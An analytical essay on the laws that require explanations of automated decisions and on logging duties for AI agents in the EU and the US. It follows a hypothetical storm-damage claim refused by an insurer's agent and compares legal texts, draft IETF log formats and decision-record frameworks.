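> We are refusing your claim of 4,200 euros for damage to your roof. Your policy covers wind damage only from force 8, which begins at 62 km/h. The weather station nearest to your house has no data for that night, so we treated the peak of 55 km/h measured at the next station, 19 km away, as the wind speed at your house. Our software made this decision and no employee checked it. If you think this reading does not show how strong the wind was at your house, you can tell us why. Where nobody can determine the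 wind force at the site, we must presume a storm if you prove that the wind damaged sound buildings nearby, or that your house was in such good condition that only a storm could have damaged it. Photographs or a roofer's report can help. You can write to the claims review team by 30 April, and an employee will decide again. You can also complain to the insurance ombudsman.

The formulaic letter omits both the condition that failed and the data the insurer used, so she can reply only that she disagrees. The specific letter shows that the insurer relied on a reading from 19 kilometres away, which is the weak step she can challenge. It also includes what proof would count and who will look at it.

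The insurer can write the specific letter only if the harness logged each weather query and its result. An employee drafting it would have to read the clause to the end, and might then notice that the agent had never considered the presumption of a storm. Even this letter does not explain why 19 kilometres is close enough, because the run left no record of a reason, and any reason written for the letter would be a post hoc rationalisation.

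### Who owes an explanation

| Duty | Who must explain | What the person learns | When | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 296 of the EU's founding treaty (TFEU); Article 41 of the EU Charter | EU institutions and agencies | The reasoning behind the decision | With the decision | Ask the EU courts to annul it |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation responsible for using the person's data | How it used the data to reach the result | On request, normally within a month | Demand a human, state a view, contest the decision |
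| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline | Use whatever remedy other law provides |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Providers that host users' content | The restriction, facts, ground, use of automation and redress | By the day the restriction starts | Complain to the platform, an out-of-court body or a court |
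| US Regulation B | Lenders | The principal reasons for the refusal | Within 30 days, or on request if the notice says so | Correct the problem and reapply, or sue over a defective notice or discrimination |

Only the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would help the homeowner. Her insurer is not an EU institution, a lender or a host of online content. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for storm damage to houses.

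The treaty duty is the oldest and most general. According to Brandes, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) requires an institution to disclose its reasoning in a "clear and unequivocal" way. That standard leaves open how much of the evidence the reasons must mention. An Australian statute that Brandes cites is stricter on this point. When a law there requires written reasons, the decision-maker must state its findings on the important facts and identify the material that supports each one. The formulaic letter would not meet this requirement because it never identifies the wind reading.

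Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has the most detailed list of what the reasons must include. A provider that removes a post or suspends an account must state what it restricted and, if relevant, where and for how long. It must give the facts it relied on and disclose any use of automation. It must also name the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to seek redress. The reasons must be specific enough for the user to seek that redress effectively. An insurer under such a duty would have to send something close to the specific letter, although platforms' own statements often don't explain why the content fell under the ground they cited.

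### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask the organisation responsible for using the data (the controller) for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

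The leading case on what that phrase requires is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the company added nothing and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

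The Vienna court that heard the next stage of the case appointed an expert to say what the customer should receive. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

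The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because the person could not understand the reason for the result from either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The company also had to explain why it had sent her a good score but given the operator a bad assessment.

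For an AI agent, the equivalent of the formula is the event log. An insurer that sent the homeowner forty pages of tool calls would disclose a great deal without explaining the refusal. But a shorter explanation lets the insurer choose what to leave out, and a summary would tend to omit details like the blank reply from the nearest station. The words "actually applied" limit that choice, since a summary that presented 55 kilometres an hour as the wind at her house would misdescribe what the agent did.

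The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended such counterfactual explanations because an organisation can give them without revealing how its model works. In their example, an applicant who learns that the lender refused the loan because of low income can object that the lender's income data are wrong or incomplete.

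This works because the applicant knows her own income. The homeowner's counterfactual would be "at 62 km/h we would have paid", which is true but gives her no way to question the 55 km/h figure. A controller could therefore follow the CJEU's suggestion and still leave the person with no argument against the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where people change their circumstances to get a better result, from contestation, where they argue that the decision should change. It finds that counterfactuals and two other common explanation methods are of limited use for contestation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, also warns that a counterfactual is unlikely to be enough to contest a decision in court.

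#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell the customer more. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a general exclusion. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

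The insurer might claim, for example, that its instructions to the agent are a trade secret. Under this procedure, a judge would read them even if the homeowner never did. The judgment does not give her the general right the expert wanted, to check the explanation against other people's scores, so she depends heavily on the authority or court to find out whether a plausible explanation is true. They may be unable to do this if the insurer holds the agent's chain of thought only in encrypted form.

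#### Scores and drafts that people rely on

Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a lender could avoid it by having an employee sign a refusal that a credit agency's score had already determined. The agency could say it had only calculated a number. The CJEU closed this gap in 2023 in C-634/21, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

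This may also matter for agents whose work a person approves. If the homeowner had claimed 6,000 euros, a claims handler would have had to approve the refusal. A handler who read only the agent's summary would draw strongly on it. SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court would have to extend the ruling to cover a draft that never leaves the insurer. The argument for doing so is strong, since an employee's click to approve the refusal would otherwise remove the homeowner's right to contest it.

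### Article 86 and its two dates

Article 86 of the AI Act was written for decisions that involve a human. It applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The article excludes the annex's critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

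The right under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR will often cover decisions that software makes alone, so Article 86 matters most where an official or employee decides with the software's help. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not give a right to contest the decision.

It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu says it takes effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general starting date of August 2026 did not move.

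However, the postponed part includes the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no listed system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so it owes no explanations before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that legislators who changed so many other dates would have changed this one if they had wanted to. The claimant's reading fits the text better, but awkwardly, it means deployers would owe explanations sixteen months before the Act's logging duties require them to keep the material needed to write them.

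### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice must either contain the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them.

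America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

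The rule requires the lender to give its actual reasons, so a false reason breaks it, however specific. The rule is much less strict about detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. By that standard, the insurer could explain the storm refusal as "wind speed". A user whose video is removed from a European platform has a right to fuller reasons than an American whose mortgage application is refused.

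The regulator has also withdrawn its guidance on AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that the complexity of their algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) said that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when none of its reasons fits. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

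Lenders no longer have the regulator's statement of how the rule applies to AI, but they are not exempt, and the duty remains in the commentary. A copy on the site CustomsMobile, checked for updates in August 2026, still states that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form. For instance, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

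Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks in the state must then disclose that they used AI in a decision affecting a customer, show the customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and provide a way to correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. The right to see the data would have given the homeowner her best argument, if the bank's equivalent of the blank weather reply counts as data the AI "used".

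### How a decision arose and why it should stand

Some of these duties concern how the decider reached the result, and others concern why the result is acceptable. Brandes traces this distinction to work by Henin and Le Métayer, who argue that for an algorithmic decision to be legitimate, the decider must be able to justify it as well as explain it, and people must be able to contest it. Cobbe draws a similar distinction in English public law, between explaining how a decision came about and giving the reasons for it.

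Saying that the software compared a reading of 55 with a threshold of 62 explains the storm refusal but does not justify it. To justify it, the insurer would have to show that the policy allows refusal on that reading, which means defending the 19-kilometre distance and addressing the presumption. Sometimes an organisation justifies a result without explaining it, by finding a sound reason that its system did not use. Cobbe warns that public bodies may offer such retrospective justifications for automated decisions.

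The legal duties roughly follow this distinction. Regulation B requires little explanation. The GDPR, as the CJEU reads it, requires a fuller one but does not require the controller to defend the principles it applied. DSA Article 17 requires the facts and an explanation of why the rule covers them. The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 of the AI Act could mean either, and a deployer will probably choose the less demanding reading and describe the procedure.

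A justification is usually more useful to someone who wants to object, because it states the premises that must be true for the refusal to stand. Testing the justification still requires an explanation. If the insurer justified its refusal by saying that it had checked the wind at the site, only an account of the two weather queries would show that it had not. Cobbe raises the related problem that the law may need a way for an official who signs off an automated result to show that they did more than adopt it. A letter in the official's name cannot show this, however well it justifies the result.

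### Whether explanations give people any power

Critics object that individual explanations shift work onto the people with the least power. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports the argument that a right to contest leaves the burden of appealing to the person harmed by the decision. For example, the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* had a final judgment in her favour in October 2019, but in February 2025 her case was going back to a court in Vienna to settle what the company had to tell her about a contract worth 10 euros a month. The company could reasonably expect most people to give up before then.

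*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) argues that people need information to understand a decision, decide whether to contest it and support their case if they do. If the homeowner isn't given a reason, their right to have an employee review the decision gets them only a second reading of the same file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats such information as only a "basis" for contesting, because success also depends on conditions such as legal safeguards.

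Both arguments are sound, and together they favour giving people a remedy along with reasons. The objection is strongest against Article 86 and Regulation B, which give people information without obliging anyone to reconsider. It has less force where the decision-maker must reopen the case on request, as under GDPR Article 22. Even there, an individual cannot discover that an agent has refused a thousand other claims because of wind readings taken far away. Finding that pattern requires an auditor with access to all the records, and for a claim worth a few hundred euros, an audit may be the only realistic check.

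There is little direct evidence on how much explanations help in practice. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) notes that few papers had treated helping people contest decisions as a goal of explanation. It cites a study by Binns and colleagues that tested how different styles of explanation affect people's perceptions of justice, but did not examine contestation. A user study that Brandes cites comes closer in method, and found that the structure of a disclosure affects whether it achieves its purpose. However, those disclosures covered how organisations process personal data, not the grounds of a decision.

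People's sense that a decision was fair is a poor substitute for the missing measure, because an explanation can make them more content with a wrong decision, which helps the decider but harms the person affected. *Conceptualising Contestability* points out that an organisation could in theory shape the content and presentation of an explanation to make a challenge less likely. The polite, formulaic letter to the homeowner might have that effect.

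A useful experiment would give one group the formulaic letter and another the specific one, with some refusals correct and others wrong, and record who objects and on what grounds. The specific letter should increase objections to wrong refusals much more than objections to correct ones. If it increased both equally, it would be encouraging people to complain without helping them recognise errors. *Beyond XAI* warns that the stand-in tasks common in explanation research often lack a decision defined well enough to contest, so participants would need a real policy clause and something to lose.

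## Logging duties and technical standards

A refusal letter can be specific only if the facts behind it were logged. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs of what their AI systems did, but this duty does not cover the agent that refused the storm claim. For nearly all systems that are covered, the Act does not specify what the log must contain.

### What the AI Act asks for

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires the provider to keep these logs. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26* gives the deployer the same duty. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits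 the system's purpose and is at least six months. Both articles allow other law, particularly data protection law, to change that minimum.

An insurer that builds an agent on another company's language model and uses the agent on its own claims is both provider and deployer. The company that supplies the model is normally neither, so the logging duty does not cover its stored copy of the model calls.

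According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, support the provider's monitoring once the system is in use, and let deployers monitor its operation. These purposes all serve people who run or supervise the system, and do not include letting people test the grounds for decisions about them.

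VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, calls the record-keeping requirements strict, but they are much less strict about a log's content than about having one. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A regulator could use that phrase to reject a log with two lines that each record only that a call to the weather service succeeded, though a provider could also argue that such a log is enough.

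The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. A similar rule for the storm run would preserve the time, the weather station, the reading of 55 kilometres an hour and the name of any claims handler who checked it. It could still omit the blank reply from the nearest station, because the biometric rule covers only input that produced a match.

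*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight. That is plausible, since a handler who approves a refusal without reading it leaves the same "approved" entry as one who checks every reading. The paper's interpretation of the law is less convincing, because the legislators required logs to identify human verifiers for biometric systems but not for other systems.

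These articles give the affected person no right to the logs, so that person depends on the separate right to an explanation in Article 86. By contrast, the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority. The authority must request the documentation from the provider or deployer where necessary.

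### Which agents have to log

The European Union postponed all three articles through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 without changing their wording. Under the new Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

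The regulation does not exempt systems for being agents, and its new list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes "Agentic AI". Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, and most of what agents do, including writing code and answering customers, is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The storm agent is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, from the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, confirms that the list's insurance entry covers only life and health insurance. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a commentator's post, says most guides wrongly include motor and property pricing. The entry names only risk assessment and pricing, so even an agent that refuses health insurance claims may fall outside it.

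A public authority in the EU that used the same agent to decide on disaster relief would probably have to keep six months of logs, although a private insurer would not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance and grant or deny it.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose can also avoid the duty if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, and does not profile people. An agent that sorts incoming relief applications by type might qualify, but one that refuses them would not. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for European actuaries, lists this exemption among the points that the Commission's guidelines are meant to clarify.

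The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date from the Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a credit agent in November 2027 could run it without a logging duty as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

This rule is hard to apply to agents because operators often replace the model but keep the same instructions and tools. A recital to the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new model can decide the same application differently, so there is a good case for treating the replacement as a change of design, although the lender could say that it had always planned to update the model.

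### Standards still in draft

A finished standard could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. One project, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. Another, the European prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European one matters more for compliance because once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers.

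In autumn 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting their guidance on logging. An August 2026 document that maps its log format to the European standard cites that standard with the prefix "pr", which marks a draft. Anyone designing an agent's log that autumn had Article 12 to work from, but no harmonised standard to supply the details.

The document is one of three 2026 drafts that specify what an agent's log should record. All three were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. The drafts are not binding. Anyone can submit one, it lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and, as Zhao points out, the word "MUST" in a draft creates no legal duty.

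*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a format for logging every event in an agent's session. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes a signed record each time a control point allows or blocks an action. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, and includes a short list of audit fields. An IETF working group has adopted this last draft and continues it under the name AIMS. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it.

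| | Agent Audit Trail | Signed decision records | Draft behind AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | Each event in a session | Each permission decision, and entry into each state others may need to know about | Each authorisation decision, and any later withdrawal of access |
| Who acted | Agent and its version | No fixed field | Agent, and the user it acts for, if any |
| What it did | Type of action, tool name, fingerprint of the parameters | The action allowed or blocked | Tool or resource, action requested |
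| What the tool replied | Fingerprint only | Not covered | Not required |
| Blocked actions | Yes, with optional reason codes | Yes, signed like permitted ones | Yes, as part of the authorisation decision |
| Rule behind a decision | Optional reference | Not covered | Not required |
| Retention | Recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, 6 for others | No period | The deployment's own security policy |
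| IETF status | Individual proposal | Individual proposal | Adopted by a working group |

All three would record that the insurer's harness let the refusal letter go out, but none would record the wind speed. The Agent Audit Trail comes closest to recording it. Each of its records has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the outcome and whether the harness wrote the record before or after the action. For the storm run, it would show two calls to the weather service and two replies. But Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes, which are short values calculated from the data. A changed reply would have a different hash, but nobody can read the reply from the hash.

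If the harness also filled in the optional field for reply size, an auditor might notice that the first reply was suspiciously short. To see the 55, the auditor would need the raw data, which Sharif allows the operator to keep in a separate store. The format sets no retention period for that store, even though it would hold the evidence that matters to the homeowner.

In B's draft, a "denial" means that the control point stops the agent from acting. The insurer's refusal of the claim would appear there as an "allow", because the harness permitted it. If the claim were for 6,000 euros and the control point stopped the agent from sending the refusal without a handler's approval, many logs would show nothing, because no letter went out. B argues that records of denials are the ones people most often need and least often keep, and requires a signature on each. The draft also calls for a record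 when a case enters a waiting state, so a claim stuck with a handler would be logged. These records show whether the agent had permission, but they could be complete without mentioning the policy clause.

The AIMS draft's seven minimum fields include the action requested but not its details, as Zhao notes, so a record could show that the agent sent an email without naming the recipient. Kasselman and colleagues want deployments to be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards, but for the storm run, their minimum fields would let a reviewer reconstruct little beyond the permissions.

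The Agent Audit Trail's claims about the AI Act are not a good reason for an organisation to adopt it. The August version says that the Act takes full effect in August 2026, although the postponement was already law. It also says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. It presents the requirement to record each period of use as a general rule, when it applies only to biometric systems. These mistakes do not affect the format's technical merits. It links records by hashes, so a later change to one entry can be detected from the next, but some events may never have been recorded.

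### Longer periods in other fields

Some other laws protect applicants better than the AI Act because they require organizations to keep the information behind a decision. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems, including inputs and outputs, for four years. Under Regulation B, American lenders must keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and their statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

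Three years after an agent rejected a job applicant in California, the employer would still have to hold what the agent read and what it returned. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but after 2 December 2027 it will only require employers to keep logs for six months, and it will not specify which inputs to log.

### Privacy and deletion

The first model call in the storm run contained the homeowner's claim form, with her name and address. The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. An insurer that stores every model call in full for years, in case of a dispute, may struggle to justify the practice.

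However, the GDPR sometimes allows or requires an organisation to keep data. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Article 18 also lets a person demand that an organisation keep data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim. The homeowner could use this right to make the insurer keep the log, provided she knows it exists and asks before the insurer deletes it.

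Hashing everything is a poor compromise. Short, predictable replies can be recovered from their hashes, although Sharif says that nobody can recover the original data from a hash. Someone who knows the weather service's format could hash every plausible wind speed and see which result matches. The draft itself acknowledges that hashed records may contain personal data. If the homeowner asks for erasure, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, its time and the reason for deletion. A reviewer can then see that the record of a tool call existed, but not what the tool returned.

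Logging selectively would serve both sides better. The facts most useful in this dispute are the two stations, their distance from the house, the two replies and the version of the clause. They reveal very little about the homeowner when linked to a claim number. The insurer could keep these facts for years and delete her bank details and the full model calls much sooner.

An insurer cannot rely on the model provider to keep a spare copy of its AI agent's records, because providers delete data on their own schedules. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept business customers' API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a homeowner takes six weeks to find a lawyer, the provider's copy may already be gone. For high-risk systems, the amended Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information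 and technical access needed for compliance. An insurer outside the Act would have to negotiate such a term without that legal requirement behind it.

### The storm run a year later

Even if the AI Act applied to the storm run, it would not require anyone to keep the log for a year. Its longest retention period is ten years, for the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must keep. An authority could therefore read how the agent was meant to work long after the record of what it did was gone.

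The firmest rule for the insurer is in German commercial law, which requires businesses to keep for six years the commercial letters they receive and copies of those they send. Supervisory and accounting rules may add duties for particular documents.

| Trace | Must it survive a year? | Value in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Only for a high-risk system, as technical documentation | Shows the clause version and the approval rule |
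| Claim file | Yes, at least the claim form | Holds her account of the damage |
| Event log | No; six months for a high-risk system | Shows the blank reply and the distant station |
| Chain of thought | No | May show how the model treated the distance, if anyone can read it |
| Model provider's copy | No | Could confirm what the model received |
| Weather service's log | No | Could confirm both queries |
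| Database entry | Perhaps, under accounting rules | Adds little to the letter |
| Letter | Yes | States the ground of refusal |
| Delivery log | No | Shows when the letter was sent |
| Decision record | No rule requires one | Would hold the judgement about distance |

Claims under German insurance contracts normally expire three years after the end of the year in which they fell due. If the insurer refused the claim in March 2026, the homeowner could sue until the end of 2029. The insurer could lawfully have deleted the event log the day after the refusal. It would still have the letter in which it stated that the wind did not reach force 8, but unless the weather service had kept its own log, nobody could then establish that the reading came from 19 kilometres away.

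## What a decision record must contain

No law requires the insurer to keep a decision record of the storm refusal or specifies what the record must contain. In studying what such records should contain, a group at the University of Cambridge starts with the whole life of an automated system, from the plan to buy it to the last audit, while Brandes starts with a single decision and what people may later want to do with its record.

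### From commissioning to investigation

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls an automated process reviewable if the people who run it keep the records that someone else would need to assess it. The paper borrows this approach from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. It applies the approach to systems that use machine learning, whether the software decides alone or a person decides with its help.

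They object that much research tries only to explain models, although many problems begin in a system's purpose, its design or the way people use it. In the storm case, for example, the insurer's model compared 55 with 62 correctly, but the staff had given it no instructions for what to do if the nearest weather station had no data.

| Stage | Steps | What to record | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
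| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aims and justification, risks and how the organisation reduced them, contracts and audit rights | Why the insurer let an agent refuse claims without a person |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data, design choices and rejected options, test measures and results | Results on old storm claims, including some with no local reading |
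| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Procedures, inputs and outputs, human involvement, unusual events, follow-on actions | Both weather replies, the approval check, the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Reasons for each audit, findings, remedies, what the organisation disclosed and to whom | Who read the log after an objection, and what the homeowner received |

An insurer that rents a language model does little model building itself. Its nearest equivalent to that work is writing the agent's instructions, choosing a weather service and testing the agent. For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of "what actually occurs", because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

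To choose what to record, the organisation works out who may have to account for each step and to whom. The information should be relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who receive it. Accuracy includes completeness, so a log that omits the blank weather reply is inaccurate even if every entry in it is correct. Proportionality concerns the level of detail. An auditor checking the 5,000-euro rule needs the amount and the approval, but not photographs of a roof. The raw event log could meet all four requirements for an engineer and still be incomprehensible to the homeowner.

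Cobbe and colleagues warn that keeping everything takes up vast storage, exposes personal data and makes the useful entries hard to find. But the people who build a system often keep too little by accident, because they don't realise that a reviewer will need a particular detail. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". For example, an engineer could easily filter out blank replies as clutter.

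The framework offers a method for choosing which records to keep but leaves their format to later guidance. Two insurers could apply it carefully and still disagree about whether to keep the blank reply. A reviewer would also have to reconstruct a single refusal from contracts, test reports and logs in several departments.

Some of the information a reviewer needs is held outside the insurer. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the chain of data that leads to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects on other systems. Organisations usually lose track of data once it passes to someone else, so a faulty sensor can cause harm several systems away without anyone tracing the harm back to it. For the storm refusal, the record would trace the 55 back to the weather service and its instrument, and the refusal forward to any system that uses it, such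 as one that sets the homeowner's premium.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend an existing web standard for such chains to AI agents. Their software links each prompt, model response and tool call to the later results that depend on it. They tried it on a metal 3D-printing process in which an agent's decision about one layer influences its decision about the next. A chain like this could show that the 55 led to the refusal, but not why a reading from 19 kilometres away was good enough.

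### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes begins with that missing step. Organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but often don't record how someone applied a rule to the evidence. Later readers then read too much into the outcome, taking "accepted" to mean "true". A colleague at the insurer who finds "refused" in the claims database two years later may conclude that the homeowner invented the storm.

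Brandes derives the contents of a record from four things a reader may want to do with it: explain the decision, bound it (see how far anyone may rely on it), re-derive it from the same material, and challenge it. He arrives at ten questions and defends each with a removal test. A question stays if a reader can no longer do one of the four things when the record answers only the other nine. Without a statement of what the refusal does not establish, nothing in the record corrects the colleague's conclusion. Without a route for objections, the homeowner has nowhere to send her photographs, even if she fully understands the refusal.

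| Question | Needed to | Answer for the storm refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The homeowner claimed 4,200 euros for storm damage to her roof. |
| 2. Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | The nearest station had no data for that night, and the next one was 19 km away. |
| 3. What material did the decider consider? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The claim form, the blank reply and the reading of 55 km/h. The harness did not give the model her photographs. |
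| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The agent, under the insurer's rule that only refusals above 5,000 euros need a claims handler. |
| 5. Which rule did it apply, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The storm clause requires force 8, which begins at 62 km/h. The agent treated the distant reading as the wind at the house. |
| 6. What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four | Refused, for this damage on this night only, until someone reopens the claim. |
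| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | That there was no storm at the house, or that the homeowner was dishonest. |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The weather service has not corrected the 55 or recovered data from the nearest station. |
| 9. Can someone re-derive it? | Re-derive | The comparison of 55 with 62, yes. The judgement about distance, no, because the run left no reason for it. |
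| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The reading does not show the wind at the house, or her evidence supports the presumption of a storm. She can write to the claims review team by 30 April, or to the ombudsman. |

The specific letter the insurer could have sent the homeowner would cover most of this, but it leaves out what the refusal does not establish, what it depends on, and whether anyone can repeat it. Leaving out what the refusal depends on could cost her money. If the nearest station's data turned up in May and showed 70 kilometres an hour, the refusal would no longer have a basis, but nothing in the letter would prompt anyone to reopen the claim.

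Brandes does not require that a reader be able to re-derive the decision, but if it can't be re-derived, he wants the record to identify the part that nobody can repeat. A reader is better off knowing that the decision involved judgement than assuming it was calculated. He also wants the decider to write the record when it issues the decision. A record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a post hoc rationalisation.

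The decider's answer to why the matter was unsettled also determines whether it has to write a decision record at all. Leaving this test to an agent is risky. The storm agent compared 55 with 62 as if the answer were obvious, so it would probably have classed its own refusal as mechanical and written no record. The insurer would do better to require a record whenever the harness detects certain conditions, such as a blank reply or a station more than a few kilometres from the house.

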